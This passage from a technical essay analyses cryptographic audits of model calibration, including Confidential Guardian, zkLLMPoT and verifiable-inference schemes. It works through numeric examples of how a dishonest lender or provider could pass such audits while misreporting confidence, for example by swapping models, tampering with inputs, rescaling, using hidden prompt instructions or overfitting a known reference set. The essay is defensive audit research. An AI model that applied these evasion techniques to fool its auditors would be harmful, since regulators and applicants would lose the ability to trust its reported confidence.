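The proofs in the previous section were mostly files that anyone could check later. Confidential Guardian uses an interactive proof, in which the auditor holds secret keys. For every hidden value x, the provider has a tag M and the auditor has a key K and a number Δ, which is the same for all values. They satisfy

M = K + Δ × x.

With Δ = 7, K = 10 and x = 3, the tag is 31. To reveal the value, the provider sends 3 and 31, and the auditor checks that 10 + 7 × 3 = 31. To claim 4 instead, the provider would have to send the tag 38. It doesn't know Δ, so it would have to guess, and in practice Δ comes from a range so large that a guess almost never succeeds.

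Tags also make addition take very little work. If a second value is 5, with a key of 20 and a tag of 55, the provider adds the tags to get 86 and the auditor adds the keys to get 30. The new tag is valid for the sum, since 30 + 7 × 8 = 86, and neither party had to send anything. Multiplying two hidden values does require messages. Rabanser and colleagues chose the ECE partly because the totals for each bin need little more than addition. Most of the work is in proving the model's predictions.

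The same keys prevent anyone but the auditor from relying on the proof, which cryptographers therefore call a designated-verifier proof. An auditor who knows K and Δ can calculate a valid tag for any value, so a record of the conversation could be forged. An auditor who secretly told the lender Δ would let it prove anything. The survey *SoK* covers this family of protocols, called VOLE-based after the technique that supplies the keys and tags. It notes that the verifier's private state makes it harder to prove a statement to many verifiers or in public, and that the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

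If a regulator runs the audit, applicants therefore have to trust the regulator's result. A second regulator would have to repeat the full audit. *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head* describes a variant whose proofs anyone can check, but it needs about twice as much communication as the best designated-verifier protocols. Confidential Guardian doesn't use this variant, but the calibration test doesn't depend on which type of proof is used.

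### Results on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on each of five datasets, calibrated it with temperature scaling, and then used Mirage to lower its confidence in one region:

- Gaussian is an artificial dataset of points in a plane, in three classes. The region is a rectangle inside one class.
- CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs, which the model sorts into 20 categories. The region is willows, within the category of trees.
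- UTKFace consists of photographs of faces, which the model sorts into 12 age groups. The region is white men.
- Credit asks whether a borrower will repay. The region is people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home-improvement loan.
- Adult asks whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The region is married people in professional specialty jobs.

The arrows in the table show the change from the honest model to the attacked one. The target confidence follows from the formula above.

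| Dataset | Reference cases | Share in region | Target confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Gap in targeted bin after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 420 | 5.31% | 43.3% | 97.62% → 97.58% | 0.0327 → 0.0910 | 0.3721 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 1.00% | 19.3% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 0.0662 → 0.1821 | 0.5845 |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 22.92% | 22.1% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 0.0671 → 0.1728 | 0.3287 |
| Credit | 9,000 | 2.16% | 60.0% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 0.0094 → 0.0292 | 0.1135 |
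| Adult | 9,769 | 8.39% | 55.0% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 0.0109 → 0.0234 | 0.0916 |

The ECE at least doubled on every dataset and roughly tripled on Credit. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would miss the increase.

The gap in the targeted bin understates the gap for people in the region. On Credit, the attacked model was right for 93.73% of them. If its confidence for them was close to the 60% target, their gap was about 0.34, three times the 0.1135 measured in the bin. The bin's gap is probably smaller because the bin also contains people whose outcomes are hard to predict. If the model is well calibrated for those others, they make up about two thirds of the bin. An auditor who suspected the targeted group and tested it directly would therefore see a much larger gap.

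### No single ECE tolerance separates honest models from attacked ones

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a tolerance of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03 for the ECE, since real models are never perfectly calibrated. Their tables report errors but not whether each result passes, so the comparisons below are calculated from the reported errors.

With an ECE tolerance of 0.03, the top of the suggested range, the honest models for Gaussian (0.0327), CIFAR-100 (0.0662) and UTKFace (0.0671) fail, and the attacked models for Credit (0.0292) and Adult (0.0234) pass. No single tolerance would sort all ten models correctly, because it would have to be at least 0.0671 to pass every honest model and below 0.0234 to fail every attacked one.

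The test in the printed algorithm is better at catching the attack. The targeted bins on Credit and Adult have gaps of 0.1135 and 0.0916, so both attacked models fail at 0.03. But the three honest models that failed before fail again, because an average gap above 0.03 requires at least one bin with a gap above 0.03. The tables don't give the largest gaps for the honest Credit and Adult models, so readers can't tell whether those two would pass or work out the false-alarm rate of the algorithm as printed.

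A separate tolerance for each dataset would solve the problem in these experiments. An ECE tolerance of 0.02 separates the two Credit models, and 0.10 separates the two CIFAR-100 models. Rabanser and colleagues recommend first studying the errors typical of calibrated models and setting looser tolerances for complex data such as images. But an auditor who sees only the lender's secret model doesn't know how well calibrated an honest version would have been. The auditor would have to train comparable models, whose calibration error might differ from an honest lender's for innocent reasons.

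### A rise too large for the region to explain

The result for CIFAR-100 is odd. Willows make up 1% of the reference set, or 100 of 10,000 cases. Changing the confidence of one case can move it from one bin to another. This changes the total of each of the two bins by at most 1, so it changes the ECE by at most 2/10,000. All the willows can therefore change the ECE by at most 0.02.

The ECE rose by 0.116. Even if the willows had the largest possible effect, more than four fifths of that rise must have come from changes to other pictures, which the attack was supposed to leave alone. The Credit results suggest the same thing, but less strongly. The region contains 2.16% of cases and has a gap of about 0.34, so it should add about 0.007 to the ECE, but the ECE rose by 0.020.

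This makes the attack look easier to detect from the ECE than it has to be. The network in the lemma changes nothing outside its region. On CIFAR-100, a provider with such a network would raise the ECE from 0.066 to at most 0.086, instead of to 0.182. An auditor could still find the low confidence in the affected bin, but the overall ECE would look much like that of an honest provider's image classifier.

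### How strongly the provider lowers confidence

Rabanser and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger values of ε. This raises the target confidence, which makes the attack harder to detect but less useful to the provider. With ε = 0.8, the target on Credit is 90%, and a lender with a threshold of 60% would turn away hardly anyone. The gap in the targeted bin fell from 0.1135 to 0.0419. On UTKFace, the overlap between the confidences inside and outside the region rose from 0.11 to 0.91, where 1 means they are indistinguishable.

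Rabanser and colleagues also tried ε = 0, where the correct answer gets no more probability than the others and the model starts to misclassify inputs in the region. On UTKFace, overall accuracy dropped from 56.91% to 42.28%. They conclude that an accuracy audit would easily detect this version.

That is much less clear for Credit, where the region is small. Accuracy inside it fell from 93.61% to 51.34%, but overall accuracy only fell from 91.71% to 90.96%. An auditor who has never seen the honest model would have no reason to find 90.96% suspicious. The calibration check doesn't help either. The model gives these people a confidence of about 50% and is right about half the time, so its report is accurate. Its ECE is 0.0138 and the gap in the targeted bin is 0.0254, both within a tolerance of 0.03. (Another bin could still fail, since the tables give only this one.)

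The lender here has destroyed information instead of misreporting it, and the result resembles the pooled scores that pass any calibration audit. The lender loses accurate predictions only for people it wanted to turn away. An auditor would have to compare the lender's accuracy within the group with a benchmark model's to notice.

### When the reference set misses the region

The protocol can only measure gaps for the kinds of people in the reference set. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by removing a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the region's cases from the reference sets of the four real datasets. Detection got worse with each step. They report these results as diagrams, without error figures or detection rates.

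Even with the whole region removed, the models still looked slightly underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the attack spills over to similar inputs just outside the region, because a neural network's outputs change smoothly. For CIFAR-100, slight underconfidence is hard to reconcile with the table. Removing 100 cases from a set of 10,000 can't lower an ECE of 0.1821 below about 0.174, which is far more than slight miscalibration. The published figures don't explain the discrepancy. An auditor shouldn't count on any spillover, since a provider that followed the lemma would leave almost none.

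Even an honestly drawn random sample can miss a region. On the Credit dataset, 1,000 random loans would include only about 22 members of the targeted group. The auditor should choose a small group like this in advance and sample from it directly.

### What the proof costs

Rabanser and colleagues ran the protocol on a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip, which played both provider and auditor. They measured the time and data for the three small models and estimated them for the two image classifiers. Multiplying the figures for one case by the size of the reference set gives these totals:

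| Dataset | Time per case | Data per case | Total time | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.033 s | 440.8 KB | 14 seconds | 0.19 GB |
| Credit | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 63 minutes | 25 GB |
| Adult | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 s (estimate) | 1.27 GB (estimate) | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | Under 333 s (estimate) | Under 1.27 GB (estimate) | Under 39 days | Under 12.7 TB |

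An hour of computing is a trivial expense for an annual audit of a lender. The test ran on one machine, so it didn't include the time the two parties would need to exchange the data over a network. At 100 megabits per second, the 25 GB for Credit would take about 33 minutes and the 6 TB for UTKFace between five and six days. A strict audit takes no more computing or data transfer to prove than a lax one with the same cases, because the tolerance doesn't affect either.

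For larger models, Rabanser and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several machines or using fewer cases. Fewer cases would be enough to catch a crude attack. With 500 UTKFace cases, the proof would take about 46 hours. About 115 of them would come from the region, and by Hoeffding's inequality the gap in a bin of that size can be measured to within about 0.13, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.33. But a small set can't show that a model is well calibrated, because measuring the gap in a single bin to within 0.03 takes 2,050 cases by the same inequality, or almost eight days of proving at the UTKFace rate.

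These models are much smaller than a language model. ResNet-50, the network used for UTKFace, has about 25 million parameters, while the systems in the previous section prove inference for models with tens or hundreds of billions. Some of those systems are fast enough that a calibration proof for a language model no longer looks absurd. The provider would have to combine them with the bin totals, and the statements they prove would have to include the confidence.

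### What a pass guarantees

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits besides the computation required and the coverage of the reference set. They assume that the model was calibrated before the attack. The protocol itself can detect a calibration error but can't show that Mirage caused it. They tested only neural networks. They also note that a provider could manipulate the training data instead of using Mirage, for example by flipping labels or adding noise to some features. They expect such methods to be harder to tune and to risk lowering accuracy. But a model trained on degraded data may be calibrated, as with ε = 0, and the protocol would then pass it.

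An appendix extends Mirage to models that predict a number along with a margin of error. The attack widens the margin in the chosen region. Confidential Guardian can't currently test such models because its algorithm counts right and wrong answers.

The abstract promises "verifiable assurances that abstention reflects genuine model uncertainty rather than malicious intent". The protocol proves something narrower. A pass convinces the auditor who took part that, except with negligible probability, the following is true:

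The provider knows weights that match its commitment. When the agreed network runs with these weights on every case in this reference set, the average confidence in each of the B bins is within α of the share of correct answers in that bin.

This statement is exact for the reference set. As in any calibration audit, extending it to future applicants requires a random sample and a margin for sampling error. In a bin with 600 cases, the margin is about 0.055 at 95% confidence. A pass with α = 0.03 would support the claim that the gap for applicants in that bin is below about 0.085, as long as the lender keeps using the model it committed to.

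## Where the combined checks leave gaps

Suppose the lender's model has passed Confidential Guardian's audit and computes a confidence of 88% for an applicant, but the applicant gets a letter saying that the model was unsure and an analyst will review the file. The audit does not rule this out because it covers the audited model's confidence on the reference cases, while the letter also depends on which model the lender ran, what data it used, and what it did with the result.

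### Linking the audit to each response

The lender could pass the audit with one model and serve another. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars polluted less in official tests than on the road. It proposes that the provider publish a hash of the model's weights, called a commitment, with its evaluation results. Any later proof about a response has to match that hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the auditor can sign the commitment so that customers know which model passed.

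Confidential Guardian's printed algorithm commits to the model's weights with tags that only the auditor can check, so an applicant can't use that commitment to confirm that a later proof uses the audited model. To make that possible, the lender would also have to publish an ordinary commitment and prove during the audit that it contains the same weights.

The lender's network is small enough that proving every decision is feasible. At the rate measured for the Credit model, proofs for 100,000 applications would take about 12 hours of computing and 279 GB of data. But these proofs are interactive, so each applicant would have to take part in one. For a large language model, proving each response takes dozens of times as much computing as generating it.

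South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately, keep a record of the input, the output and the hash, and prove the record later. They point out that this weakens the guarantee slightly. A later proof shows that the committed model can produce this output from this input, but the provider may have used something else at the time. If a cheaper model happened to give exactly the same confidence, the applicant has lost nothing on that occasion. But the lender could tell the applicant 55% and later prove the 88% that the model computed. To prevent this, the applicant needs a signed copy of the response.

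The provider could also resend an old answer to a similar request, which would make repeated samples agree perfectly. Song prevents this in FlashProve-Next by including a fresh random number from the client in each proof.

### Checking live responses at random

A provider that can't afford to prove every response can prove a random sample. Suppose it falsifies the confidence in 1% of its responses and the auditor demands proofs for 300 chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains none of the falsified ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the provider falsifies only 0.1%, that probability rises to 0.999^300, or about 74%.

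| Share of responses falsified | Chance of missing it with 300 proofs | Chance of missing it with 3,000 proofs | Proofs needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | Almost zero | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% | 29,956 |

Random checks suit large services because the number of proofs needed hardly depends on how many responses the provider sends. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 300 proofs cost about $19. But if a service sends a million responses, a fraud rate of 0.1% affects a thousand of them.

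If a lender lowers the system's reported confidence to turn people away, the fraud takes the form of false abstentions, so the auditor can improve the odds of catching it by sampling only abstentions. If the system abstains on 10% of applicants, fraud affecting 0.1% of all applicants affects 1% of the abstentions. An auditor who checks 300 proofs then has a 5% chance of missing the fraud, instead of 74%.

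These calculations assume that the lender commits to all its responses before anyone chooses the sample. If it knew the sample in advance, it could report those confidences honestly and falsify the rest without risk. To prevent this, the lender could publish the root of a Merkle tree of the day's responses every evening, and a public random number generated afterward would decide which ones it must prove. Each applicant also has to check that the tree contains the response they received, or the lender could record 88% while telling the applicant 55%.

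The lender must also publish only one tree. Lim and Yong warn that a provider could register many candidate records and pick one after seeing the random number. If the lender prepared 20 trees with the same responses in different orders, and each had a 4.9% chance of hiding the fraud, the chance that at least one would hide it would be 63%. Lim and Yong require a service outside the provider's control to accept exactly one record per request before it releases the random number. Any retry must count as part of the original request.

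The auditor has to treat a refusal to prove a response as a failure unless the provider can justify it. Suppose the auditor excuses up to three "technical faults" in a sample of 300. A provider that falsifies 1% of its responses would have three falsified responses in the sample on average, and a 65% chance of escaping detection by refusing to prove the falsified ones.

Providers can reduce the proving time per request by proving several requests together. With a model of 1.1 billion parameters, Lim and Yong reduced it from 99 seconds for a single request to about 15 seconds each for 12. However, their method proves only randomly chosen parts of a computation, and all 12 requests share the same random choice, so the auditor can't count them as 12 independent chances to catch the provider.

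South and colleagues propose letting users pay for a proof of any response they find suspicious and rewarding them if the provider fails the check. If a proof costs c and exposes a false response with probability p, a reward of c/p covers the user's costs on average. At 6.4 cents per proof, with one response in 100 false, that reward would be $6.40. A user who can recognise suspicious responses would profit on average, but an applicant who gets a plausible "unsure" has little evidence for judging whether it is false.

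### Changes to the input

A proof of inference does not check whether the input is correct. If the lender enters an applicant's income as €18,000 instead of €81,000, the audited model may report low confidence, and the proof will still be valid. Applicants can detect the error only if they can see the data the proof refers to.

Much of that data doesn't come from the applicant. A credit bureau may supply the payment history, and an applicant who has never seen the bureau's file can't tell whether the lender changed it. The bureau could sign each file, and the lender could then prove that the model's input contains the signed values. The main obstacle is probably getting every source to cooperate.

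Committing to a language model's hidden instructions, as in FlashProve-Next, stops the provider from changing them for one user. But the committed instructions could have included "sound unsure about this district" from the start. The auditor can catch this only by running the calibration audit with the same hidden instructions and including cases from that district.

When a model searches the web or a database, the results become part of its input. Song says explicitly that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that what such external tools return is true. A provider that controls the tool could therefore lower the model's confidence by returning a false search result, without changing the model or the instructions.

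### Rescaling, thresholds and words

The number that reaches the user is often not the number the model computed. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) takes ℓ, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and converts it into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2ℓ + 3))).

Suppose a system calculates confidence as 1/(1 + e^−(2ℓ + 3)), where ℓ is computed from the token probabilities. If ℓ is −0.5, the confidence is 88%. The formula's designers chose the constants 2 and 3. A provider that replaced the 3 with 1.24 would report 56% for the same answer, and a proof that covered only the token probabilities would still be valid.

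Stated confidence also passes through software. Matta and colleagues ask for the probability in a follow-up message and use a program to extract it from the reply. The program first tries to read the whole reply as a number, then looks for a number after the word "Probability", and finally takes the first number it finds. It discards anything outside the range 0 to 1. "Probability: 85%" therefore counts as no answer, and "On a scale from 0 to 1, I'd say 0.9" counts as zero. Such replies may be rare, since the prompt asks for a bare number between 0 and 1, but a proof that the model produced the reply would not show what number the program extracted.

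Some systems express confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, each tied to a range of ten percentage points. "Very good chance" means 70 to 80% and "Highly likely" means 80 to 90%. A provider that translated numbers into these phrases could shift the phrases by one range, so that users would read "Very good chance" when the model had computed 88%.

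The simplest way for the lender to write the letter to the applicant whose prediction had 88% confidence is to set the abstention threshold higher than that. Confidential Guardian's algorithm compares confidence with accuracy and doesn't include the threshold. The lender could therefore use a well-calibrated model and require 60% confidence for most applicants but 95% for those in one district, without falsifying any numbers.

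Putting all these steps inside the proved program would close the gap. The provider would commit to its constants, phrase table and threshold along with the weights, and the auditor would test the final number instead of the model's raw output. A lender could then prove to an applicant that the confidence was below the published threshold without revealing the confidence.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), whose *zkLLMPoT* is a proof system for evaluating language models, expect public post-processing to add little proving work if it uses the results of the same run. A second run, such as a follow-up question about confidence, needs its own proof. If a different model rewrites the answer or summarises the reasoning, the provider also needs a separate commitment to that model. Song leaves such text out of the first version of FlashProve-Next.

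### Reference sets that the provider knows

If a provider has already seen the reference set, a model's results on it are weak evidence of how the model will perform on other cases. Luck and colleagues demonstrate this with a provider that knows the reference set before it commits to a model. The provider fabricates training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the reference set and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model was more than 99% accurate on the reference set and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the reference set did not reveal the attack.

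One paper examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of these, the papers describing them give too little detail for a definite verdict but suggest using public data. None of the nine certifies calibration, but the same weakness should apply to a calibration audit.

To prevent this, the lender has to commit to its model before it sees the cases, and the cases must be independent of the model's training data. Luck and colleagues prove that the results of such an audit also hold for new cases, up to a small measurable error. A few new cases are enough to expose a crude attack, because a model that is right only 30% of the time has a 0.2% chance of getting all five right in a set of five.

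In most cryptographic audits, the lender has to see the cases to run the model on them. The auditor can't safely reuse those cases, because the lender could train its next model on them, and finding replacements can cost more than the proof. Measuring the calibration gap in one bin to within 0.05 takes 738 labelled cases, so monthly audits would use 8,856 a year for that bin alone, and each loan's label takes years to arrive.

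An auditor can hide the test cases from the provider by running the test in secure hardware, but this requires trusting the chip's maker. The auditor can also use the lender's real applicants as the reference set. The lender commits to each confidence before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't adapt the model to the answers. When a loan ends, the auditor compares the outcome with the recorded confidence. This works for people who got a loan, including those an analyst approved after the model abstained. It provides no outcomes for applicants who gave up during the review, as the dishonest lender wanted them to do.

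### Updates, repeated audits and what they reveal

An audit doesn't carry over to an updated model, because the new weights need a new commitment. Users can see that the model has changed but not whether the change affects its reported confidence. A regulator could require the lender to keep serving the audited version until the new one passes. At the measured rate, repeating the proof for the Credit model takes about an hour, so the main obstacles are the supply of fresh cases and the delay to useful updates. Even if the commitment stays the same, an audit can become outdated because the population may change.

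A provider may also run many audits and publish only the best result. Suppose a model's calibration error is above the tolerance and each audit, on fresh cases, has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. After 20 audits, the probability of at least one pass is 64%. The probability is the same if the provider trains 20 such models and submits each once. In South and colleagues' system, the provider can produce the proofs without an auditor, so it could try many public datasets in private and publish only the best result, which would still be true.

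To prevent a provider from repeating audits and reporting only a favorable one, someone has to register each audit before it starts and publish every outcome, including audits that the provider abandons. The register should list attempts by provider, because a new model would otherwise start with no recorded attempts. If the rules allow 20 attempts, the auditor can also lower the error probability of each one from 5% to 0.25%. Measuring one bin to within 0.05 then takes 1,337 cases per attempt instead of 738.

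Repeated audits reveal information about the model, even though the auditor learns only "pass" or "fail" from each run of Confidential Guardian. If the auditor runs it on a single applicant, the test compares the tolerance with the difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The auditor can change the tolerance to halve the remaining range with each run, finding this difference to within 0.001 after ten runs. If the model has only two possible predictions, the difference reveals both its confidence and whether it was right. For the Credit model, the ten runs would take about four seconds of computing per applicant.

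An auditor who did this for thousands of applicants could use the results to train a copy of the model. This could happen even if the cryptography worked as intended, because it guarantees only that each run reveals nothing beyond its result. Audit rules can prevent the abuse by fixing the tolerance, setting a minimum number of cases and limiting the number of runs. But if the limit is strict, an auditor whose first test fails may not have enough runs left to find out which group is affected.

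Refusals to prove a response leak information in a similar way. When a proof covers an integer version of the model, an honest provider sometimes can't prove a response that its floating-point model produced. These refusals depend on values inside the model, so an observer who collects enough of them can learn something about those values. The rounding tolerance in FlashProve-Next is meant to make such refusals very rare.

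### Would a proof of training help?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a proof of training would exclude weights chosen to mislead, but that depends on what the lender has to prove. If it only has to prove that it ran a declared training program on committed data, the program could be Mirage, which deliberately makes the model unsure about one group, and the proof would still be valid.

The auditor could insist on an ordinary training objective, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the recorded outcome. This would exclude Mirage and networks built by hand, but the lender could still manipulate the data. Suppose it includes the record of every applicant from the unwanted district 20 times, with the right outcome in 11 copies and the wrong one in nine. If 95% of a certain type of applicant repay, the share of copies marked "repays" is

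0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 54.5%.

A model that fits this data well will predict "repays" with about 55% confidence. A proof of training would confirm that the lender ran a standard program without deviation. Luck and colleagues' attack also changes only the data, not the training process.

A useful proof would therefore also need evidence about the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses zero-knowledge proofs of dataset provenance for language models. If a credit bureau had signed each record, the lender could not alter the outcomes unnoticed, but it could still leave out the information that separates safe applicants from risky ones. Someone would have to review how the lender selected the data.

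The computation needed to prove training is also a serious obstacle. In Liang and colleagues' comparison of earlier systems, Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Confidential-DPproof, which proves that training met a privacy standard, took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters.

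### Proofs of evaluation results

*zkLLMPoT* avoids this burden by proving how well the finished model does on text chosen by the auditor. Although its title calls it a proof of training, it does not prove the training run. In 2024, South and colleagues had already built a system for such proofs that could handle many kinds of model, but the largest language model they measured had only 250,000 parameters. Proving one run of that model, which produces a single token, took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file of proving data.

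In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences. The provider then proves the model's loss on those sequences, which is the sum of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The auditor accepts the model if the loss falls within an agreed range. The proof covers the network's calculations and hides the weights, but it doesn't cover the training data, the training objective or any response to a user.

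Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a test of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but only once per model. The auditor needs less than half a second to verify a proof of 17 to 20 MiB. Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. These totals come from separate timings of the main components on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

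Because the loss depends on the model's probabilities, *zkLLMPoT* comes closer to proving confidence than a test of accuracy would. But the loss doesn't measure calibration separately from accuracy. On questions with two possible answers, a model that reports 90% and is right 90% of the time has an average loss of 0.325. A model that reports 75% and is right 97% of the time has a slightly lower loss, 0.321, although its confidence is 22 percentage points too low.

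No published system appears to prove both that a calibration audit tested the committed language model and that the same model used each user's full input to produce the final number the user reads. Confidential Guardian proves calibration, but for much smaller models. Sable can prove that a language model produced the percentage stated in its reply, but it doesn't test whether that percentage is calibrated. *zkLLMPoT* lets the auditor replace the loss with another score, so it could perhaps compute the totals for each confidence bin. Liang and colleagues report no such test, and their proof would still cover only the auditor's questions.
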